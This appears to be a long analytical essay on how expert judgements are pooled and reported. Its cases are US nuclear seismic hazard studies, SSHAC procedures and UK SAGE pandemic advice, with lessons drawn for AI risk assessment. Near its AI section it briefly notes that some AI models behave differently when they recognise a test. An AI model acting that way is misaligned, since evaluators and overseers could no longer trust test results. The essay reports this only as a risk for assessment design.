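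The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory in California, to carry out the first study. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* traces the study partly to a 1982 letter in which the US Geological Survey suggested assessing the likelihood of large earthquakes along the eastern seaboard. The NRC also recommended that the nuclear industry carry out an independent study to compare with Livermore's. A group of electricity companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do this.

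| | Livermore | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by | The regulator | Electricity companies |
| Plant sites | 69 | 56 |
| Where and how often earthquakes occur | 11 experts, working individually | Six teams of geoscientists |
| How much shaking reaches a site | Five experts, each with several models | A weighted mix of models built by EPRI's own analysts |

Both teams published their main results in 1989. According to Budnitz and colleagues, the teams' mean hazard curves differed significantly at most eastern sites, while the medians differed much less. The Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992) compared the studies because the department had nuclear sites of its own. The department found the largest differences between the medians at sites on soil rather than rock.

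### How similar medians gave different means

The experts were uncertain about their inputs, so each study produced a whole range of possible values for the annual probability at each site. A few very high values can raise the mean of such a range a long way without moving its median. The Department of Energy (1992) reports that Livermore's values roughly followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, then

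mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Suppose two teams both have a median estimate of one in 50,000. If the first team's 85th percentile is three times the median, its mean is about 1.8 times the median. If the second team's 85th percentile is ten times the median, its mean is about 12 times the median. The second team's mean is then nearly seven times the first team's, although their medians are the same.

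One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, known as Expert 5, accounted for many of the highest values. The Department of Energy noted that his input could dominate the upper part of Livermore's results, especially at rock sites. Livermore paired each of its 11 earthquake-source experts with each ground-motion expert, so Expert 5 was in 11 of the 55 pairs. If all pairs counted equally and his always gave the highest results, everything above the 80th percentile would come from his model. Reviewers questioned how he had built the model, because he had adapted data from the western United States to the East.

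Livermore's questionnaire also made the experts' uncertainty about large earthquakes look greater than it was. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship,

log₁₀ N = a − b·m

where N is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude m, a sets the overall rate, and b describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as they get larger. Livermore had asked each expert for a and b and for the uncertainty in each. But the two are linked, because the line has to fit the small earthquakes that instruments have recorded.

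If an expert thinks b is between 0.7 and 1.1 and a stays fixed, the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes varies by a factor of 10^(0.4 × 7), or about 630. If the line must instead pass through a known rate at magnitude 3.75, the factor is 10^(0.4 × 3.25), or about 20. An expert could therefore be quite sure about the rate of small earthquakes and still appear to believe in absurdly high rates of large ones.

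The Department of Energy thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty about ground motion because it had used fewer models with a narrower range of opinion, so EPRI's lower mean was not necessarily the right one. The department also found that some experts had worked on both studies and that many inputs overlapped. The studies could therefore share errors, which makes their similar medians less reassuring.

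### What the regulator did with two answers

The NRC commissioned a comparison of the two studies. It came out in 1987, while both teams were still working. Several other attempts to explain the difference followed, but Budnitz and colleagues report that none was completely satisfactory.

In 1992 and 1993 Livermore questioned its experts again, using a better method. Staff interviewed the earthquake-source experts in person and showed them graphs of the earthquakes on record. They replaced the questions about a and b with questions about how many earthquakes to expect at magnitude 3.75 and at a second magnitude, three quarters of the way from 3.75 to the largest the expert thought possible. Sobel reports that the experts' preferred values hardly changed but their uncertainty fell significantly at all magnitudes. The ground-motion experts met to discuss recent research and then estimated the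 shaking directly, for example from a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 km away.

At 0.2g, the revision cut Livermore's mean estimates by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake-source answers alone cut them about fivefold. The new ground-motion answers had no effect at some sites and cut the estimates tenfold at others.

Sobel says the revision brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's, which puts a rough lower limit on the original gap. If a thirtyfold cut brought the two means closer at some site, Livermore's original mean must have been at least √30, or about 5.5, times EPRI's. With a smaller gap, the cut would have left Livermore's mean below EPRI's by a larger factor than it had originally been above it.

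The new results do not independently confirm EPRI's, because the same experts answered again and Livermore had told them what was wrong with the first questionnaire. The change of method was still sound, since people can judge a rate they have data on better than the slope of a line on a logarithmic graph.

The revised figures were still very uncertain. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, the median annual probability of shaking above about 0.25g was one in 55,000 and the mean was one in 14,000. The 15th percentile was about one in a million and the 85th was one in 8,000. For shaking above about 1g, the mean was ten times the median.

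The NRC's staff planned to consider the revised figures in licensing decisions. For future plants, the NRC set a standard that used the median. It calculated the chance of an earthquake causing stronger shaking than each of 29 existing plants in the central and eastern United States was designed to survive while shutting down safely. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, the result was one in 100,000 a year, and designers of new plants had to use shaking of the same rarity. Expert 5's model and the flawed questionnaire had less effect on the median than on the mean, so using the median made the disagreement less important. It also meant that a small but real chance of a very high hazard would hardly affect the standard.

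The Department of Energy had needed a rule before Livermore finished its revision. Its advisers rejected the mean curves from both studies. Under the department's rule, sites with results from both studies could either use the two medians, with Expert 5 left out, or keep an older set of estimates (Department of Energy, 1992). The department multiplied the medians by a correction factor to allow for uncertainty. It expected this factor to prove too cautious and called the arrangement a reasonable interim solution.

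There was a reasonable technical case for leaving out Expert 5, but people examined his model closely partly because it changed the mean so much. An equally poor model that gave very low probabilities would have barely changed the mean and might have escaped attention. It would be fairer to test every expert's model in the same way before anyone sees the combined result.

### Three ways to pool the same estimates

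If three experts estimate the annual probability of dangerous shaking at 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.001, the pooled estimate depends heavily on the rule used to combine their numbers.

| Rule | Pooled estimate | If the highest estimate were 0.1 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.000058 | 0.00027 |
| Arithmetic mean (sum divided by three) | 0.00034 | 0.033 |

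If the regulator's limit were one in 10,000, the site would fail on the arithmetic mean and pass on the other two.

The arithmetic mean suits a government that weighs expected harm against cost, if each expert is equally likely to be right, as with the two urns of marbles. The high estimate contributes 97% of the total, so the other two barely affect the mean. Replacing the lowest estimate with zero would change the result by only 1%.

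The geometric mean suits estimates that are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, but a single estimate of zero makes the pooled result zero, whatever the other estimates are. The median protects against one expert whose estimate is far too high or too low, but it also gives little weight to one expert who has noticed a real danger.

None of these rules shows whether the expert who said 0.001 is mistaken or well informed. The other experts should probably move towards her figure if she has mapped a fault they don't know about, but it should count for little if she has used data from the wrong region. Budnitz and colleagues therefore call someone an "outlier expert" only if their interpretation is far from everyone else's and they can't support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale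 would occur throughout the north-western United States.

They suggest asking what share of all informed specialists would agree with the outlier. An outlier on a panel of five gets a fifth of the weight, but may represent one specialist in a hundred. Suppose 99 out of 100 specialists are evenly split between estimates of 0.00001 and 0.00002, and one estimates 0.001. The arithmetic mean is then about 0.000025, less than a tenth of the result from the panel of three.

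That solution assumes that a view's popularity among specialists is a good guide to the truth. Most agencies were wrong about the aluminium tubes in Iraq, so popularity would have been a poor guide there unless "informed" meant people who understood centrifuges.

Performance weighting bases each expert's weight on evidence of how well they make estimates. In the best-known version, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain the true value about 18 times. An expert whose ranges contain it only ten times is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Among well-calibrated experts, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative. The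 method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real question, which is hard to check when that question is about large eastern earthquakes.

### The procedure that followed

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to decide between the two studies, but its seven members chose to design a better method because they thought many of the worst pitfalls lay in how studies used their experts. A National Research Council panel reviewed SSHAC's report and judged that the report made substantial contributions to the foundations and practice of the field.

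SSHAC wanted everyone in a study to know which role they were playing. A *proponent* argues for a particular model. A *resource expert* knows a particular method or set of data, such as data on the faults near the site. An *evaluator* weighs all the models against the evidence. The *technical integrator* combines the judgements into one distribution and takes responsibility for it. The same person may change roles during a study, but an evaluator must not act as a proponent.

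| Level | How the study uses experts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reviews the literature and weights the models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | The integrator brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators makes its own estimates, and a technical facilitator/integrator leads the discussion and combines the results |

One study can use different levels for different questions. For a large bridge in Illinois, Budnitz and colleagues suggest that an integrator might hold workshops only on whether large ancient earthquakes had struck the area, and rely on the literature for everything else.

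At level 4, each panel member makes two sets of estimates. The first gives the member's own view and its uncertainty. The second gives the member's estimate of what all informed specialists would think if they had seen the same evidence and taken part in the same discussions. A member can therefore give a low estimate and also report that most other specialists would give a higher one.

SSHAC wanted the panel to agree that the final distribution fairly represented the range of scientific opinion. It did not expect them to agree on the best model. In its trial workshops, experts who would each have chosen a different model gave very similar weights to the whole set. Practitioners now describe the aim as capturing the "centre, body and range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is where most of the probability lies, and the range includes less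 likely values that someone can still defend. Under this wording, whether a view is defensible matters more than how many specialists hold it.

A separate peer review panel checks the science and the process. SSHAC strongly recommended that peer reviewers follow complicated studies from the start, because a badly chosen panel of experts or a misleading question is hard to correct once the work is finished. Budnitz and colleagues admit that reviewers who give advice throughout become less independent.

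*Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) revised the guidance for the NRC. The NRC says it had already published a companion guide based on 15 years of studies.

### Cost, the integrator's power and convergence

A level 4 study is expensive because every panel member has to review all the relevant data. The people running the models need at least several months between the ground-motion workshops, and the final round of individual discussions takes roughly another month. SSHAC replied that most questions don't need a panel, though it accepted that a cheaper study would give less confidence in the result. The NRC reports that American plants reassessed their earthquake hazard with level 3 studies after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

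At level 4 the integrator, who may be one person or a small team, helps choose the experts, leads their discussions, can remove them and decides how to combine their estimates. Under one set of rules that SSHAC offered as a model, an expert could lose their place on the panel for backing a single theory "to the exclusion of all others", even if that theory was right. SSHAC replied that the integrator should not act as a "super-expert" and should agree the grounds for removal with the panel in advance. The integrator must also explain the combined result to the experts and the peer reviewers. These checks make abuse easier to notice, but a reader outside the project still needs the individual estimates to see what the integrator changed.

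Discussion can also make people agree for bad reasons, such as deference to a forceful colleague. SSHAC therefore warned organisers not to push for agreement, and wanted discussion to remove only the disagreements that came from misunderstanding. After one workshop a participant remarked, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The experts may have cleared up their misunderstandings, or they may have argued until some gave in.

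SSHAC gave organisers some ways to tell these apart. If an expert's range of uncertainty is much narrower than the spread of colleagues' estimates, the organiser should ask why the expert gives the other views so little chance of being right. At its second ground-motion workshop, SSHAC collected the experts' estimates before, during and after the meeting. Publishing all three sets lets readers see who changed their estimates, and the experts' written reasons may explain why. The final estimates still don't independently confirm one another, because everyone has heard the same arguments. SSHAC thought complete independence was virtually impossible among specialists who share data, so it aimed to make them equally dependent on one another, which removes one objection to weighting their estimates equally.

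### Whether the results became more stable

SSHAC hoped that a well-run study would hold for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. In 2004, preliminary work by the US Geological Survey suggested that the yearly chance of shaking beyond the design level at the NRC's 29 reference plants had risen from one in 100,000 to six or seven in 100,000. The NRC attributed the rise mainly to newer ground-motion models. The rise shows how much new science can change an estimate, whatever procedure is used. It doesn't mean SSHAC's procedure failed, because the earlier figure came from studies done before SSHAC reported.

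The organisations stopped producing rival estimates. The Department of Energy, EPRI and the NRC jointly sponsored one new model of earthquake sources for the region, *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities*. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that the model was expected to give a higher likelihood of a given level of shaking than earlier models. According to the NRC, plants' new hazard figures have since replaced Livermore's 1994 curves.

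A shared model avoids the confusion of 1989, when officials had two official mean estimates and no good explanation for the difference. But it also removes a useful warning, because an error in the model no longer produces a gap between two studies. The Department of Energy partly addresses this by requiring someone to understand and document the technical reasons when estimates for one of its sites differ from those of the regional studies.

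Agreement and stability don't show that a hazard estimate is accurate. In *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard Maps* and recent records of shaking, Mak and Schorlemmer tested four versions of the maps against what people reported or instruments measured. They had to combine observations across whole regions, because a meaningful comparison needs a lot of data. This method can't check whether a one-in-100,000 estimate for a single plant was right.

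### What would carry over to AI tests

Livermore's mistake with a and b is easy to repeat with AI. METR's time horizon is also one of two linked parameters of a curve, the other being the slope. Asking experts to forecast each parameter separately could produce absurd predictions for very long tasks. Asking them how often a model will succeed at one-hour and one-day tasks would keep their answers closer to the available data.

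SSHAC's roles would also suit AI assessments. The 16 Anthropic employees whose survey METR criticised knew the model well and would have made good resource experts. Anthropic also asked them to act as evaluators, on a question that affected their employer. Under SSHAC's scheme, the company could argue its case as a proponent, its staff could supply evidence, and outside evaluators would make the estimates.

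A level 4 panel would take too long to assess each new AI model. Companies released new models before the laboratory trial with novices could finish, and they would likewise have replaced each model before its panel reported.

A panel could still work on questions that change more slowly, such as how much a novice's lack of laboratory skill protects against biological attacks, or how scores on simulated networks relate to success in attacking real ones. Evaluators could then combine the panel's probability distributions with test results for each new model, much as engineers combine a regional earthquake model with site data. The panel would need to meet again if models began to help people in a new way, for example by watching and correcting their laboratory work. Unlike earthquakes, attackers can respond to the analysis by looking for methods the panel left out, and some AI models behave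 differently when they recognise a test.

Performance weighting may work better for AI than for earthquakes, because many AI forecasts can be checked within months. In the trial with novices, for example, specialists and forecasters greatly overestimated how many people with AI would succeed. One result is too little to rank anyone, since a good forecaster could be wrong about a single unusual trial. But evaluators make dozens of checkable predictions a year about benchmark scores, cyber tests and human trials. If they recorded these predictions in advance with 90% ranges, a government could learn within a year or two whose ranges contain the true result about 90% of the time.

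## Consensus scientific advice to UK ministers during Covid-19

An earthquake panel can spend many months on one estimate, but during the Covid-19 pandemic British ministers needed fresh advice every few days on a new virus. Most of it reached them as a single agreed view from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The government had chosen this arrangement deliberately. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, an official review by Dame Deirdre Hine recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice".

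Baroness Heather Hallett, a former Court of Appeal judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025) judged the consensus approach effective on balance, but found that SAGE's minutes had left out minority views that could have been significant.

### From the modelling teams to the prime minister

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Specialist subgroups did much of the detailed work. SPI-M-O, the operational arm of the Scientific Pandemic Infections Group on Modelling, was responsible for most of the modelling.

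Teams at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, Warwick, Exeter and other universities built their own models of the epidemic. At SPI-M-O meetings they compared and criticised one another's results, then agreed a consensus statement for SAGE. According to a witness statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), SPI-M-O members had often settled the modelling consensus before SAGE discussed it. Angela McLean, who became co-chair of SPI-M-O and attended 89 SAGE meetings, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that she sometimes presented this consensus.

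SAGE then combined the modelling with advice from other disciplines. Its secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement. Vallance and Whitty approved the minutes and briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person. A modeller's dissent could therefore be left out of SPI-M-O's statement, SAGE's minutes or the briefing.

SAGE's scientists heard little back from the government. John Edmunds, a modeller on SAGE, told the Inquiry that Vallance and Whitty were "scrupulous" about not reporting the government's internal discussions to the scientists. Hallett thought this protected the advice from outside influence. But it meant that Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the subgroup on behaviour, could only guess which decisions SAGE had affected.

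The number of modelling teams made the advice look more independent than it was. Leon Danon, a member of SPI-M-O, thought that modellers from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the group, and that this made the advice less robust. Scotland's first modelling used Imperial's UK-wide model, scaled to the Scottish population. Wales took about 5% of the UK estimates as its own. Until the Scottish and Welsh governments had their own models, a match between their figures and the UK's was no evidence that any of the figures were right.

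### How SPI-M-O arrived at a range for R

The best-known number in the pandemic was R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The teams used different models and data, so their estimates of R differed.

Early in the pandemic, SPI-M-O's members informally agreed a range for the reproduction number. From about May 2020 they combined estimates using a random-effects meta-analysis, which Maishman, Schaap and colleagues (2022) describe in *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number*. This method produces an average and an interval around it, allowing for real differences between models as well as the uncertainty within each. Such analyses normally give more weight to estimates with narrow intervals, but Maishman and colleagues preferred equal weights because a model can have a narrow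 interval just because it ignores some sources of uncertainty.

This method can hide an outlying estimate. The number of models varied, but suppose there were ten, with nine putting R at 1.2 and the tenth at 1.7. The average is 1.25. Ignoring the uncertainty within each model, the 90% interval for the average is about 1.16 to 1.34, or 1.1 to 1.4 if the advisers round it outwards. Someone who saw only that range would not know that one team had found 1.7.

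The tenth model could matter a great deal. If each infection takes five days to cause the next, then

doubling time = 5 × ln 2 / ln R days

| R | Days for infections to double | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 36 | 1.8 times |
| 1.25 | 16 | 3.8 times |
| 1.4 | 10 | 7.5 times |
| 1.7 | 6.5 | 24 times |

The dissenting team's estimate implied more than three times as many infections after a month as the top of the published range did.

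The interval also shrinks as more teams join, even if they disagree just as much. With 40 models split in the same proportions, it would be about 1.21 to 1.29. It shows how precisely the average is estimated, not the range of scientific opinion. As with the earthquake experts, the rule for pooling estimates affects how much an outlier counts, but here the form of the published answer also matters.

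### What ministers saw in March and autumn 2020

Edmunds told the Inquiry that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it wasn't clear to him that ministers would accept such radical measures. This left a gap in the consensus in early March 2020 that a list of dissenting views might not have revealed. Other teams might also have chosen their work by guessing what ministers would accept.

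England locked down on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that a mandatory lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in the first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* by Garden Court North, whose lawyers represent bereaved families. The figure is a modelled estimate of the deaths caused by the delay, and it doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the form of the scientific advice. In *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the Inquiry blames all four of the UK's governments, whose response it describes as often "too little, too late".

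By September, ministers had more evidence and heard more open disagreement. On 18 September the government published a range for R of 1.1 to 1.4. Three days later Vallance showed the public that cases would reach about 50,000 a day by mid-October if they doubled every seven days. Under the five-day assumption above, that doubling time implies an R of about 1.6, well above the published range.

The two figures were not necessarily in conflict. The range for R described infections two or three weeks earlier, while newer data suggested faster growth. Vallance also said his chart was not a prediction. But a minister who compared the two figures without that explanation could have thought the advisers disagreed.

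Johnson also sought dissenting views. On 20 September he met with scientists who disagreed with the prevailing advice, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford University, and with Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. Heneghan continued to talk to Johnson and his advisers until 1 November. On 21 September SAGE recommended a package of stronger measures and included a short lockdown, or "circuit breaker", among the options. The next day Johnson chose milder measures, such as working from home and closing pubs at 10 p.m. He announced a second national lockdown for England on 31 October.

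The dissenters may have delayed the lockdown, but Johnson was also weighing the economic and social costs, and he already had SAGE's agreed advice. The record doesn't show what he would have done if he had heard only from SAGE. Some of the disagreements were about how much harm from restrictions was worth accepting to prevent infections, and people could disagree about that even if they agreed on the forecast.

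The government then misused the modellers' work in public. To help justify the second lockdown, it presented draft scenarios of a realistic worst case without countermeasures. Such scenarios explore what would happen under stated assumptions. Whitty said that people often took them for predictions, although the advisers hadn't presented them that way.

One scenario reached about 4,000 deaths a day, a figure the *Daily Mail* reported could be five times too high. The slide showed separate curves from several teams, and the highest attracted most of the attention. Separate estimates don't help readers much if they don't know what each one assumes. Edmunds said the press and some politicians criticised the modellers heavily when events didn't match the supposed predictions.

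### What the minutes left out

SAGE's minutes occasionally gave a confidence level for a finding, as they did on 4 November 2020, the day before the second lockdown began. Whitty told the Inquiry that SAGE should have done this more thoroughly from the start. American intelligence agencies had adopted the same practice after Iraq.

Confidence levels can't replace a record of dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, complained to the Inquiry that the advisory groups valued agreement too highly and gave minority opinions too little attention. In his experience, reporting what was in effect the majority's view could give an impression of groupthink. He also thought giving ministers a single view would lead them to consider too few options.

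Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but said ministers could learn about disagreement in two other ways. He and Vallance tried to describe the range of opinion when they briefed Johnson and others. Officials also attended SAGE as observers and could report what they heard. Hallett found both limited, because a briefing helped only the people who were present or received an account of it, and it isn't clear that officials generally felt able to challenge the minutes.

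In Northern Ireland, the advice reached ministers through even fewer people, mainly the health department's chief medical officer and chief scientific adviser. Arlene Foster, the former first minister, said elected politicians should have better access to minutes and to the reasons for dissenting views. But Hallett found no evidence that Northern Ireland's politicians had asked for SAGE's papers or those of their own advisory group. Congress had access to the dissents on Iraq's aluminium tubes and mostly didn't read them, so publishing disagreement does not guarantee that politicians will use it.

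The first members of SAGE were also likely to know and trust one another. Vallance and Whitty chose them in consultation with the secretariat, partly for their experience of earlier emergencies such as Ebola. Vallance acknowledged that choosing people who were already known could reduce diversity. Whitty replied that inviting every possible group would have left less time for the scientists to challenge one another. Both concerns are valid, and inviting more people wouldn't necessarily add more independent opinions.

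The government also did not always ask its advisers useful questions. Vallance said it often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and that requests to model very specific policies overwhelmed SPI-M-O. About 80% of the advice from Scotland's own Covid-19 advisory group responded to government requests, but the group also gave advice eight times without being asked. That freedom matters when a government hasn't thought of the right question. For example, American officials apparently asked the NSA whether anyone could bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but not how much difference a bypass would make.

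### The Inquiry's two verdicts and the government's reply

The Inquiry's first report, on preparations before 2020, was much harsher about groupthink than its second. The first report called groupthink a "systemic flaw", according to Civil Service World. The Independent reports that the Inquiry also found that advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissent, and that ministers received too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge their advisers enough. Its recommendations included the regular use of "red teams", outsiders who would challenge the government's plans and evidence.

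The second report was about decisions during the pandemic, so its more favourable verdict on SAGE doesn't contradict the first report. A planning group can share a false assumption for years because nothing happens to test it. During an epidemic, new data arrive every day, and scientists who can see them may object in public. From 29 May 2020, the government also published SAGE's advice during the emergency. In its reply to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government said it had released 684 papers and minutes by 30 April 2021. Independent SAGE, a group with no official role, became one of the most visible critics.

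Hallett thought that recording every variation in opinion would have taken too long, but she wanted future minutes to state the group's level of confidence, highlight uncertainties and explain what caused them. She also wanted advisers to give ministers a menu of options and leave the choice to them. She didn't include these changes in her 19 formal recommendations.

In its response of March 2026, the UK Government (2026) concentrated on those 19 and said it had passed the other findings to policy teams. It makes no commitment in its replies on scientific advice to publish confidence levels or dissents. On the formal recommendations that bear most closely on the range of opinion, it promised rather less than Hallett had asked for:

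| Hallett's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls for applications | A register exists and will be refreshed; open calls are a longer-term possibility |
| Publish technical advice and advisory groups' minutes as early as possible, unless there is a good reason not to | SAGE papers will come out "as and when appropriate"; the government of the day would weigh the risks |

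In its earlier response to the Inquiry's first report, the government proposed letting advisory groups set their own agendas and arranging two-way feedback between experts and lead officials. These changes could help scientists raise problems that ministers hadn't asked about, but ministers still wouldn't learn which scientists disagreed with the consensus.

Ministers also have to ask for advice before better advice can help. The BBC reports that the Inquiry found the government devised Eat Out to Help Out, its subsidy for restaurant meals in August 2020, without any scientific advice. Because nobody consulted SAGE, a fuller statement of its disagreements would not have affected the decision.

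### The case for a single voice

Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer during the pandemic, gave the most practical defence of consensus advice. He said that if advisers had offered Johnson a range of opinions, Johnson would inevitably have asked which one to follow. The decision would then have rested on one person's preference instead of a view that many scientists had discussed and tested.

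Vallance's private notes, which describe Johnson's trouble with basic ideas, give some support for this. In July 2020 Vallance wrote that the prime minister "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". Other ministers and officials also found technical advice hard to follow, so it would have been absurd to hand them ten models and ask them to judge between the methods.

The advisers' defenders also say that critics misunderstand what "consensus" meant. McLean distinguished it from a compromise. Whitty said that SAGE should state a central view, include the spread of opinion around it where necessary, and not claim a consensus where scientists didn't have one. A January 2024 submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) argues that the process did not require anyone to suppress dissent, and that many participants had described robust discussions.

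These are good descriptions of how a consensus should work, but the minutes of a robust discussion can still leave out the losing side. Van-Tam's argument goes too far if he meant to rule out a short account of the main disagreement. Advisers can recommend a central estimate and say in two sentences who disagrees and why, which would still have given Johnson a recommendation to follow.

Graham Medley, the other co-chair of SPI-M-O, estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by at most two days. Infections that double every seven days grow by about 22% in two days, so even this delay mattered. Hallett nevertheless thought the delay worthwhile to get a view that several disciplines had tested. Collecting the individual estimates need not have added to the delay, because the modelling teams had already produced them.

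Consensus advice can also make it easier for politicians to avoid responsibility. Ministers used some version of "following the science" at 15 of their 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Critics told the Inquiry that the phrase implied there was one settled scientific view and that the science dictated the policy. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, saying that scientists gave advice and politicians then took the decisions. The system was supposed to work that way, but the public could hardly tell that from the slogan.

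### Uncertain experts and contradictory experts

People who argue for a single voice assume that officials or the public will react badly to less certain advice. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, and the results depend on whether experts agree that the answer is uncertain or contradict each other. For example, if two advisers both say that R is between 1.1 and 1.5, a minister has an agreed range. If one says 1.1 and the other says 1.5, the minister may consider the same range but also has to deal with a conflict.

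In the three studies in *Conflict Aversion*, Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred two sources that gave the same vague message to two that gave precise but conflicting ones, even though the information was equivalent. They also considered the conflicting sources less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, though, preferences were almost evenly divided. Pandemic advice is mostly about bad outcomes, so these results give only limited support to the idea that ministers would be averse to conflicting advice.

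Professionals also react to conflicting forecasts. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) asked 78 French actuaries to price insurance when the probability of a loss was known, when forecasts of it were imprecise and when forecasts conflicted. They charged least when the probability was known and most when forecasts conflicted. In a later experiment with American insurers, *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011), conflicting forecasts tended to raise prices more than imprecise ones did for floods and hurricanes, but less for house fires.

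Conflicting advice did not stop the insurers from setting a price, and charging more can be a sensible response to a sign that one group of experts has missed something. A government might also respond to conflicting advice with more caution. In a pandemic, however, caution could mean restricting people's lives sooner or waiting longer before doing so, and the insurance studies cannot show which a minister would choose.

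The best evidence on trust is about communicating uncertainty rather than disagreement. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

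That is a good reason to publish a range for R instead of a single figure. But the experiments did not set one expert against another, so they don't show how people would react to hearing that Imperial and Warwick disagreed.

There is even less evidence on officials. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave national security professionals written scenarios with probabilities in either words or numbers. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. So the form of an estimate can change what officials want to do, but this experiment also tested precision rather than disagreement between advisers.

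The experiments support giving ministers an agreed range where one exists. They don't justify inventing agreement or leaving out the reasons for a split. In the invented example of the ten models, SPI-M-O could have told ministers that R was probably between 1.1 and 1.4, but that one team put it at 1.7 because that team gave more weight to the latest hospital admissions. Ministers could then have asked when the next admissions figures were due and whether their decision could wait until then.

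## The International AI Safety Report and standing expert panels

Unlike SAGE, which gave one government an agreed view of one virus, the International AI Safety Report is meant to give all governments a common account of what AI can do and what harm it might cause. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. The United Nations and the European Union have since appointed standing panels of experts, and in October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a task force on AI inside the American government.

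These bodies come closer than any others to unified assessment of AI, and their rules show what could happen to a dissenting view. However, none of them routinely tests new models and gives ministers an agreed estimate of each one's dangers.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the report's second full edition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and led a writing team of more than 30 people. An advisory panel, whose members were nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, gave technical feedback on a draft. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented. The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report.

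Governments therefore have less control over this report than over the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, the chair and the secretariat first seek a consensus when the advisory panel disagrees, and the chair decides if they can't find one. Panel members who disagree with the near-final version of the report can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's covering notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), adds that the report should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider field disagree.

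The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no appendix of differing views. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that contributors differ on some points, but don't list those points there. They also state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual writer, adviser or government. An official reading this can't tell whether, for example, China's nominee accepts a particular finding, whereas the 2002 estimate on Iraq named the agencies that dissented.

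### Two disagreements about the future of AI

The report uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to show the range of possible progress by 2030.

| Progress | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
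| Slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer and correct some of their errors | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month, under broad direction | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

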